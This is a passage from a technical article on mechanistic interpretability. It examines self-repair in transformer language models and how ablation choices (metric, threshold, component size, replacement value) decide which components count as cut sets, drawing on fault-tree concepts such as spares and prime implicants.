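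McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two responses differ. A component's output $x$ equals $u$ in the intact network and 0 when the component is removed. The final output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component's response. Under pure erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. Under pure self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x = 0$, so $y$ is always $u$.

Ablating $x$ alone leaves the output unchanged under both self-repair and erasure. Under self-repair, ablating both components takes the output from $u$ to 0, so the pair is a cut set, but under erasure the output is already 0 before any ablation, so there is no behaviour for a cut set to remove.

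### Single heads on ordinary text

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when the ablation is smaller and the text is ordinary. They ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, mostly on a million tokens of The Pile, the large text collection used to train Pythia. Because a head usually matters on only a few tokens, they focused particularly on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

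Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model they tested, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens it was negligible, and on others it more than made up for the lost head, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct logit. In Pythia-410M, head 14 of layer 20 had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicted how much ablating the head would lower the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all this.

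They found it somewhat reassuring that the repair is incomplete, because a few components matter far more than the rest and ablation can usually still detect them after partial repair. This is less reliable when repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers of GPT-2 small, or when a component is close to the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later attention or MLP layer can respond. The only thing left to change is the final LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size, $S$, before the model computes its logits. (Some models, including Llama, use a variant called RMSNorm, which has the same effect here.) If the size after ablation is $S'$, then for a head in the last layer

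$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the residual stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 12 = 0.24$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.27. The formula for self-repair then gives 0.23, nearly half of the direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

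Ablating a head that strongly predicts the right token tends to shrink the residual stream, because such a head usually writes in the same direction as other components. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation shrank the stream on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. The ablation method therefore affects how much repair an experimenter sees.

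Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect. They calculated this share for each token, set negative values to 0 and values above 100% to 100%, and then averaged over the tokens where the head mattered most. Their discussion also describes the figure as a share of the repair, but the calculation gives a share of the direct effect. They warn that the figure may partly reflect tokens on which LayerNorm's repair exceeds the head's entire direct effect.

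Later studies found that normalisation plays a smaller role in this compensation. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that it contributed at most 0.21 logits, and that it slightly increased the damage when more than about 140 heads were ablated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the response they audited. The disagreement probably comes partly from whether a study measures a logit or a logit difference. Scaling by 1.02 adds 0.24 to a logit of 12 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

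Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling had created the apparent backups in GPT-2 small. They recorded the scale at every LayerNorm in the intact model and reused those values after ablating the name movers. They ranked the other 141 heads by how much each head's ablation effect had grown. They scored the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

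Freezing the scale raised this score from 0.941 to 0.983. The eight backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore made unrelated heads look more important after the ablation, which added noise to the ranking. It may also account for some of the backups' growth, but not most of it.

The final rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so apart from small constant terms it cannot change which of two words scores higher. It therefore cannot prevent a failure defined as the wrong name outscoring the right one.

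### Neurons and heads that stop subtracting

A component can also appear to compensate for an ablation because it had been cancelling part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, though no other component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

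Much of the MLP response came from a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In three other models, the neurons that responded most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run, as anti-erasure requires, but in Llama-7B only the most responsive neuron typically did.

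The neurons involved in the repair vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, researchers looked at the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron made the list for more than 16% of these tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the few neurons with large effects are only part of the MLP response.

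Attention heads can do the same thing. GPT-2 small's negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, do it through copy suppression. To test what these heads respond to, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, left the prompt unchanged but replaced the name movers' signal with the one from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The two heads then attended almost equally to Mary and John, with differences in attention of 0.08 and 0.0006, so without the original signal they had no particular name to suppress.

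It was less clear whether copy suppression would explain self-repair in other models. In another training run of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that subtracted less from the correct name after an ablation, but it attended equally to both names in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues have since measured the effect in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads they identified normally lower the logit difference by 0.41. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads reduced that suppression by 0.32, the figure used in their accounting.

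Head 10.7 begins to help once the name movers are removed. It must be doing more than ceasing to subtract, because that alone could only restore what it had been taking away.

### Heads that take over

A head is a replacement only if it contributes to the answer after the ablation. Head 10.6 in GPT-2 small does so in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. In the intact model, it already attends to the correct name with a weight of 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are ablated, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head adds 0.01. Its contribution is positive both before and after the ablation, so the increase cannot merely come from the head subtracting less.

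Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that such heads wait for a failure and then switch on. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activation of these neurons step by step from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the paired statement ($\lambda = -1$). They describe the contribution of a later unit $r$ as

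$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

They found approximately straight lines, not the flat line with a sudden rise that a unit would give if it switched on at some point of failure. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units they could test. In 52 of those 68, which they call counterweights, the slope was negative, so the unit contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models.

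The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could reach in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, all of them counterweights. It also fits the gradual response Gong and colleagues measured, in which the backups' outputs grew almost exactly linearly as the name movers weakened, by 15% in total.

The backups can still be real. If removing the name movers corresponds roughly to $\lambda = 0$, head 10.6 has an own contribution of 0.21 and a slope of −0.14, which lowers its total contribution to 0.07 in the intact model. A pure suppressor also has a negative slope, but its own contribution is zero or less. The slope shows that a unit responds to the missing signal, but the unit can replace part of what was removed only if its own contribution is positive.

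### Larger models repair less

Among six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, Gupta and colleagues found that the larger ones compensated less for removed parts. For the same direct loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, more than made up for the loss and ended 0.05 above its original logit difference, while the largest, with 12 billion, ended 0.38 below. The strong repair that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore not mean that large models are generally robust.

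One reason is that the larger model has less suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.2 (about 5%), compared with 1.1 (about 25%) in the smallest model. The other heads also restore less. When the direct loss was around 0.8, their net response made up for about 80% of the loss remaining after the release of suppression in the smallest model, and about 9% in the largest.

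Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, to check which responses mattered. This table shows how far the logit difference fell, with negative numbers meaning it rose.

| Pythia model | Direct loss | All heads free to respond | Backups held | Backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
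| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair came from suppressors. Holding the backups increased the damage by 0.15, and also holding the suppressors increased it by another 0.65. In the largest model, holding the backups increased the damage by 0.30, although the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. So large models still have heads that reduce the damage, but other changes may cancel much of their effect. The columns don't divide the repair exactly, because holding a head also affects the components after it. In the three largest models, the damage with both groups held exceeds the original direct loss.

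The 70% from the Chinchilla-style model and the much lower figure for Pythia-6.9B (about a third in this table) are compatible because they come from different experiments. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a single logit, while Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads, used prompts about names and measured a logit difference. Gupta's group saw a similar trend in another model family, OPT, but haven't tested other behaviours. A redundancy result from a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one.

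### Which responses are real spares?

Engineers classify spares by how likely they are to fail while idle. In the dynamic fault trees described by Ruijters and Stoelinga, a SPARE gate replaces a failed primary unit with a backup. Each backup's normal failure rate is multiplied by a dormancy factor between 0 and 1 while it is idle. A hot spare has a factor of 1, so it can fail as easily as a unit in use. A cold spare has a factor of 0, so it cannot fail until the system activates it. A warm spare has a factor in between, like a spare tyre that ages slowly in the boot of a car.

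This comparison is a proposal, since none of the language-model studies above uses these categories. An ablated component has no failure rate, but a backup can be classified by how much of its contribution after the ablation it already makes in the intact model. For head 10.6 this share is $0.07/0.21$, or one third, and it is about the same for the eight backups as a group, so they resemble warm spares.

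| Response to an ablation | In the intact model | Afterwards | Closest engineering term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel head | does part of the work | carries on as before | hot spare |
| Takeover head | does a little of the work | does more | warm spare |
| Fully dormant head | does none of the work | takes over | cold spare |
| Copy-suppression head or erasing neuron | works against the answer | stops subtracting | not a spare |
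| Final normalisation | rescales every contribution | rescales by a larger factor | not a spare |

Head 9.7 is close to a hot spare, since its effect was nearly the same with and without the name movers. Head 10.2 is closer to a cold spare, since its effect in the intact model was about a sixth of its effect after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every score computed by testing components one at a time in the intact model. A researcher would have to remove the primary component to find the backup.

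Ablating a real spare along with the primary component increases the damage, so the two can belong to the same minimal cut set. Ablating a pure suppressor along with the head it suppresses makes no further difference, because the suppressor stops subtracting once that head is removed. All components share the final normalisation, so it is a possible common cause of changes throughout the model, not a spare for any particular component.

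Dynamic fault trees also exist because the order of failures can matter. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a switch that activates a backup. If the switch breaks before the primary unit, the backup never starts, but if it breaks afterwards, the backup is already running and the system survives. Order normally doesn't matter in ablation experiments, because the weights are fixed and every run starts afresh with the whole set of components removed. An ordinary fault tree is therefore enough unless the ablation begins partway through a generated text.

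### Why models have self-repair at all

Users run language models with all their parts intact, so it is unclear why training would produce backups for name movers. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or any related method, so dropout isn't required, though it could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. They conjecture that ordinary training sometimes damages components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they have no direct evidence for this "natural dropout".

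In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models on clean number sequences, then tested them on new sequences in which some of the numbers were corrupted. The models often still gave the right continuation. This experiment damaged the inputs rather than removing components, but it shows that a network can learn to tolerate damage without being trained on damaged examples.

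Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair may be an artefact. Ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, and its reaction to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Rescaling by LayerNorm fits this explanation, but the rest of the evidence fits it less well. Ahmad and colleagues found their straight lines while keeping the altered neurons within their natural range. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and size of effect, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise reports that compensation in image models depends on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

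The iterative inference hypothesis explains self-repair as a by-product of how the model normally works. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. If an early head fails to copy the name, a later head can correct the error. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than fill in for missing heads. They also found that the backups started copying the name when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. That is equivalent to deleting everything between the two groups, however, so it doesn't identify which missing signal caused the change.

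Rushing and Nanda also fed some heads their own output as additional input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as if its task were already done. But other heads contributed more, which the iterative inference hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the removal of previous token heads and induction heads. Iterative inference may therefore apply to tasks that many heads can do, such as copying a name, and not to steps that depend on a few specialised heads.

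Gupta and colleagues propose a narrower explanation for copy suppression. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference calculated after each layer rises above its final value and then falls, which suggests that later suppression corrects an overshoot. In the two largest models, the difference is highest at the output, and there is also little suppression to release. At successive stages of training, the amount of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. However, Gupta and colleagues observed training without intervening in it, so some other change could have caused both. The measured overshoot also depends on the method used to read predictions from the middle layers.

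## Defining what counts as failure

Self-repair often restores a behaviour only partly, so which sets count as cut sets can depend on the threshold for failure. It can also depend on the prompts, the metric, the size of the components and what replaces an ablated output.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two of them ablated in the same way. It describes an ablation method by six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what value to substitute, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Testing a cut set settles the last two, because the test starts from a normal run and ablates the set itself, but leaves the other four open.

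### Behaviour and prompts

The model is more likely to solve all the prompts in the same way if the set is narrow, such as the sentences about Mary and John, but the result may not apply to other prompts. A broad set avoids that problem, but *Mechanistic Tomography* warns that averaging over diverse prompts can blend several mechanisms and describe none of them accurately.

Scores can vary widely even within a narrow set of prompts. Miller and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues by ablating everything outside it. The circuit kept a larger share of the logit difference when the sentence named the subject before the indirect object than when the order was reversed. Across individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A set of components can therefore be a cut set on average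 and still leave the behaviour intact on many prompts, so the share of prompts on which the behaviour fails is worth reporting.

A researcher also needs to measure a behaviour that the ablation should leave intact, because an ablation that breaks the whole model will break the behaviour being tested too. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6%, while a general score fell by only 1.0%. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0% on average.

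*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested grammar in seven families of models with the same kind of control and got a less reassuring result. Mean-ablating the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop would have occurred whichever units the researchers ablated.

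### Metric

The logit difference between the two names changes even when an ablation has a small effect, and it is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers both logits equally. However, it compares only those two names, so it can stay high even when the model is about to write another word. Accuracy is closer to what a user sees, but it doesn't change until some answers do.

A drop in the logit difference doesn't show by itself whether the answer changes, because that also depends on the starting value. *Mechanistic Tomography* measured a drop of 1.869 on one template after removing the eleven name movers and backups of GPT-2 small. It calculated the resulting logit difference of −0.369 by subtracting this drop from 1.5, a starting value chosen as an illustration. Subtracting the same drop from the 2.57 that Gong and colleagues measured in the intact model would leave 0.70, with the correct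 name still ahead.

The order of averaging matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated what percentage the circuit kept. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentage for each prompt first, and averaging afterwards, gave substantially higher scores. An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Intact | Ablated | Share kept |
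|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200% |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.2 | 57% or 125% |

The 57% is the ratio of the two average logit differences, and the 125% is the average of the two shares. The ablation removed 43% of the behaviour according to the first calculation but improved it by a quarter according to the second. The second calculation gives great weight to prompts on which the intact model's logit difference was close to zero, which probably explains the outliers that Miller and colleagues saw.

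### Threshold

Which ablations count as failures depends on the threshold, as Gong and colleagues' measurements show. The logit difference fell by 11% of its intact value when the name movers were ablated, 12% for the backups, 51% for both groups together, 51% for the S-inhibition heads and 52% for the induction heads. Gong and colleagues don't set a threshold, so the thresholds below are examples. The unit of counting in the table is a whole group of heads.

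| Failure means losing at least | Minimal cut sets among the measured groups |
|---|---|
| 10% | {name movers}, {backups}, {S-inhibition}, {induction} |
| 25% | {name movers, backups}, {S-inhibition}, {induction} |
| 50% | the same as at 25% |
| 60% | none |

The model is the same in both rows, but its fault tree changes with the failure threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the name movers and the backups are each a cut set, so the tree puts them under an OR gate, as if the model needed both. At 25%, the tree puts them under an AND gate, as alternatives.

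The result in the 50% row depends on a narrow margin. Removing both groups leaves 1.27, just under half of 2.57 (1.285), so a slightly different sample of prompts could take the pair off the list. The other choices can also move a result across the threshold. For example, the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues measured for the name movers does not count as a failure even with a 10% threshold.

A low threshold counts even slight weakening or noise as failure, and a high one may miss damage that matters in practice. It is safest to choose the threshold before measuring anything and to report whether the cut sets change at nearby values. If the threshold falls in a gap between clusters of results, as the 1.5 used earlier does, small errors are less likely to change which results count as failures.

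To set the lower limit, one can estimate how much change removing a useless connection causes. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) added a random path of connections to a circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change in the circuit's score. They repeated this up to 10,000 times, assuming that the added connections were useless. A connection in the original circuit counted as needed only if removing it caused a larger change than 90% of these removals.

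The IOI circuit failed this test, as did a circuit for the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and about half from the second without making either circuit less faithful. Because their test detects any effect of a removal, even one too small to destroy the behaviour, it sets only a minimum for the failure threshold.

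### Component size

Large components keep the number of combinations manageable, but they can hide redundancy. If a researcher treats all eleven name movers and backups as one component, that component is a cut set of order one and looks indispensable. If the researcher splits them into two groups, the groups form a cut set of order two, and if each head is its own component, the heads contain cut sets of some higher order that nobody has fully mapped. The order of a cut set therefore means little unless one also knows the size of the components.

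Researchers can also ablate the connections between components. Ablating a head changes the input to every later component, while ablating one connection changes only what a single later component receives from that head. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit partly in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when they ablated every token position, not only those outside the specified circuit. They recommend testing a circuit at the same level of detail as its original description.

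The choice of components can create or remove an interaction. *Mechanistic Tomography* used a small transformer compiled from a program, so each part's function was known. The program detects the letter A followed by the letter B. If the detector counts as one component, adding up separate effects predicts the output perfectly. If only its two inputs count as components, their separate effects explain about half of the variation in the detector, and the prediction becomes perfect only when their joint effect is included.

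### Ablation type

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists five replacements in use. The reasons below for and against each one draw on several studies, and the warning signs are partly a matter of judgement.

| Replacement | In its favour | Sign that it suits the question badly |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | needs no reference prompts and also removes constant output | the component seems necessary, but its output hardly varies between inputs |
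| Mean over reference prompts | keeps the component's usual constant output | the result changes with the number or kind of reference prompts |
| Output on another prompt | uses a value the model really produces | the model starts to favour the other prompt's answer |
| Constant that minimises the model's loss | damage cannot be due to a badly chosen constant | the fitted constant supplies part of the answer |
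| Noise added to the input | needs no second prompt | unrelated abilities fail as well |

Two ablation methods can disagree about whether a connection is necessary and both be right, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. A compiled transformer reports, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position. Zero ablation removes that information, so by that test the connection is necessary. Replacing the connection's value with the one from the same position in another text changes nothing, because the two values are identical, so by this test it is unnecessary.

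Earlier researchers had used this model to compare three algorithms for finding circuits. They took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although the algorithms ablated parts of the model by substituting activations from other inputs. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to match the ablation method and made all three algorithms work on connections, and they all then recovered the circuit perfectly.

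For the sentences about Mary and John, Miller and colleagues say the choice between zero and mean ablation depends on how the researcher defines the task. Zero ablation is suitable if the task includes whatever makes the model write a name at all, and mean ablation is suitable if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

The choice of prompt that supplies the replacement can also hide components. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, induction head 5.5 ranks second of 144 heads when the replacement comes from a sentence with three unrelated names. When it comes from the original sentence with the two names swapped, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. The swapped sentence still repeats a name in the same places, so heads that detect the repetition presumably produce much the same output for both sentences.

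In many models, zero and mean ablation give similar results when a few parts are removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a loss of 36.3% on GSM8K with mean ablation and 40.6% with zero ablation. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the correlation between losses under the two methods was 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven model families, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five families are very close to zero, so the two methods insert almost the same value. The averages in GPT-2 are often far from zero, so the choice of method is likely to matter in that model, which is the usual test case for circuits.

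The replacement value matters much more when a researcher keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that it had identified as responsible for a prediction and obtained scores of 81% with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with values from other inputs. When it kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. Zero ablation looked best because it also deleted components outside the circuit that had been working against the answer.

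*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Zeroing all heads outside one comparison set preserved 69.9% of the accuracy, but zeroing the set itself lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of interfering heads. Path sets found with zero ablation therefore need more checking than small cut sets do.

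### Circuits that hold for only some replacement values

A replacement value is only one of many that a component could produce. Hadad and colleagues checked whole ranges of values in small image classifiers. They first found circuits in the usual way, removing neurons or filters one at a time as long as the output stayed within a set tolerance of the full model's output. They held the removed parts at zero in one version and at their mean in the other.

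They then used verification software to test each circuit against every combination of values that the removed parts could take as the input varied within a small continuous region. This table gives the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout:

| Images | Found with zero | Found with mean |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% |
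| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Neither method was consistently better. Using the verification test during the search raised the share to 100% with circuits of about the same size, so the original circuits hadn't failed merely because they were too small. But each CIFAR-10 circuit then took about 5,400 seconds to find, compared with a tenth of a second before.

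When a circuit fails this test, ablating everything outside it is harmless with one replacement value and destructive with another, so whether those components form a cut set depends on the value. The percentages come from small vision models and may be quite different for language models. Instead of verification, one can repeat an important ablation with several replacement values and check whether the conclusion changes, which takes less computation.

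### When removing more restores the behaviour

Minimal cut sets describe a system completely only if it is coherent, which requires that removing more parts never restores function. GPT-2 small can violate this condition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 ± 0.15, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75 ± 0.14 (95% confidence intervals). The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few odd prompts cannot explain the result.

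Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. The increase occurs because, without the circuit, what remains of these heads' output favours the wrong name.

This violation matters only for certain failure thresholds. If the intact logit difference is about 3.56, as Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit leaves about −1.2 and ablating every head leaves about −0.1. Both are failures if failure means losing at least half of the original value. The condition is violated only if the threshold lies between the two results, for example if failure means that the wrong name leads by at least half a logit.

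Shi and colleagues had observed the same pattern when ablating connections. For both IOI and the greater-than task, ablating the complete model did less harm than ablating the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with ones from prompts with certain words exchanged, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Unlike zeros, activations from another prompt carry information that can push the model towards a wrong answer.

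They also removed connections from the IOI circuit step by step, and its faithfulness didn't fall steadily. They give the negative name movers as one example of a mechanism behind this. Their metric may also contribute, because it measures the distance from the full model's score in either direction. If removing a head that works against the answer makes the circuit do better than the model, the metric counts that as damage. A researcher testing when a behaviour is lost should use a metric that falls only when the behaviour gets worse.

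Coherence can also fail without any large ablation. For example, mean-ablating the negative name movers undoes the damage from ablating the name movers. Whether this happens depends on the ablation type. The figures in *Mechanistic Tomography* imply that removing the name movers alone lowers the logit difference by about 0.30 with mean ablation but raises it by about 0.12 with zero ablation. Zero-ablating the name movers therefore caused no average loss to reverse, and zero-ablating all five heads left the logit difference 0.77 above its intact value. Self-repair that overshoots, leaving the behaviour stronger than before the ablation, could have a similar effect.

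### Prime implicants

A fault tree for a non-coherent system needs NOT gates, because some failures occur only if a particular component is still working. Prime implicants then take the place of minimal cut sets. A prime implicant is a combination of failed and working components that guarantees the top event, but would not if any of its conditions were removed. In a coherent system, prime implicants contain only failures and are the same as minimal cut sets.

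Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, illustrate this with three cars at a crossroads. Cars A and B, one behind the other, face a red light, and car C has a green light. Let $A$ and $B$ mean that those cars fail to stop, and $C$ that car C fails to drive on. A bar means that the failure does not occur. If A fails to stop and C drives on as it should, they collide. If A stops properly and B does not, B hits A from behind. The accident is therefore

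$$\text{Top} = A\bar{C} + \bar{A}B,$$

where a product means "and" and a plus sign means "or".

There is a third prime implicant that the formula doesn't show. If B fails to stop and C drives on, an accident follows whatever A does. The consensus law brings it out: whenever $AX + \bar{A}Y$ holds, one may add $XY$. The full list is

$$\text{Top} = A\bar{C} + \bar{A}B + B\bar{C}.$$

Engineers often simplify such a list by deleting the working conditions, which here leaves the minimal cut sets {A} and {B}. Sharvia and Papadopoulos (2008) review the dispute over this shortcut in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*. Supporters argue that components nearly always work, so the deleted conditions are almost certain to hold. Critics reply that this isn't true in extreme conditions, such as when a storm hits a power supply, and that the shortcut can produce false cut sets.

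The supporters' argument is reasonable for ablations that remove only a few components, because all the others are still working. It fails for tests that keep a small circuit and remove everything else. The shortcut can also fail for small sets containing components that work against each other.

The name movers provide an example, although *Mechanistic Tomography* doesn't analyse them this way. Suppose failure means that mean ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 0.2. If we consider only the name movers and the negative name movers, the prime implicant is "name movers ablated, negative name movers working". Deleting the second condition gives {name movers} as a cut set, which wrongly predicts that the behaviour also fails when all five heads in the two groups are ablated.

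Prime implicants also show the order in which to repair components. Sharvia and Papadopoulos describe a system that fails if A and B have failed and C works. If all three have failed, an engineer should repair C last, because repairing it while A and B are still broken would make the system fail. Similarly, restoring one ablated head while others remain ablated can make a language model fail.

In a coherent system, one can test whether a cut set is minimal by restoring each member in turn. This is not enough in a non-coherent system, where restoring any single member may bring the behaviour back while restoring two destroys it again, so one has to test every smaller non-empty subset. For the eleven name movers and backups, that means testing 2,046 subsets instead of 11.

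### A check with nested sets

Testing every pair of nested sets is impossible in a model with 144 heads, but a sample can reveal whether coherence is a reasonable assumption. The following procedure is a proposal that follows from the definition:

1. Fix the prompts, metric, threshold, component size and replacement value.
2. Put the components in random order and ablate them cumulatively, so that each set contains the one before it.
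3. Record every case in which the behaviour is lost at one step and returns at a later one by more than the measurement error, using the same prompts throughout.
4. Repeat with many random orders.
5. Repeat again, starting from each cut set that one intends to report and adding other components to it. Begin with those whose removal improves the behaviour.

Testing 100 random orders of 144 heads takes 14,400 runs over the prompts, or 1,200 if one measures at only 12 set sizes per order. If none of the 100 orders shows a recovery, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all such orders would.

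The last step is needed because random orders are poor at finding specific combinations. The three name movers come before both negative name movers in only one random order in ten, and by then many other heads have usually been removed too. Removing the name movers first and the negative name movers next tests the combination directly.

If the check finds recoveries, a different threshold may avoid them, as in the comparison of 26 and 144 heads. The researcher can also hold the opposing heads at their normal outputs and state this as a condition of the result. Otherwise, the researcher can report prime implicants for the components involved.

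Hadad and colleagues propose a more radical solution by defining failure so that coherence is guaranteed. A set counts as a cut set if at least one allowed combination of replacement values destroys the behaviour. Adding another component to the set cannot undo the failure, because one of its allowed values is the value it would have had anyway. Their proof requires that the allowed values include those the model produces on the tested inputs, and that any mixture of allowed values for different components is also allowed. The drawback is a stricter standard for circuits, which must now work with every allowed replacement. Sampling replacement values in a language model can show that a set is a cut set in this sense but cannot prove that a set isn't one.

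## Telling interchangeable parts from parts that are needed together

Two components that both matter for a behaviour may be interchangeable, like a name mover and its backup, or the behaviour may need both at once. Interchangeable parts form one cut set of order two, while parts that are needed together are each a cut set of order one. Ablating components one at a time therefore finds the parts that are needed together but misses the interchangeable ones. The reverse experiment, which restores one component at a time, finds the interchangeable parts but misses those that are needed together.

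### Removing one part or restoring one part

Noising puts a corrupted activation into a normal run, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that they are not mirror images. A tiny network from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Two heads, A and B, each output 1, and a final step turns their sum $x$ into the network's output. If that step is $\max(x-1,\,0)$, the network needs both heads (AND). If it is $1-\max(1-x,\,0)$, either head is enough (OR). In a third version, B outputs 1.5 and the final step is $\max(x,\,0)$, so the contributions add up (ADDER).

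| Heads working | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

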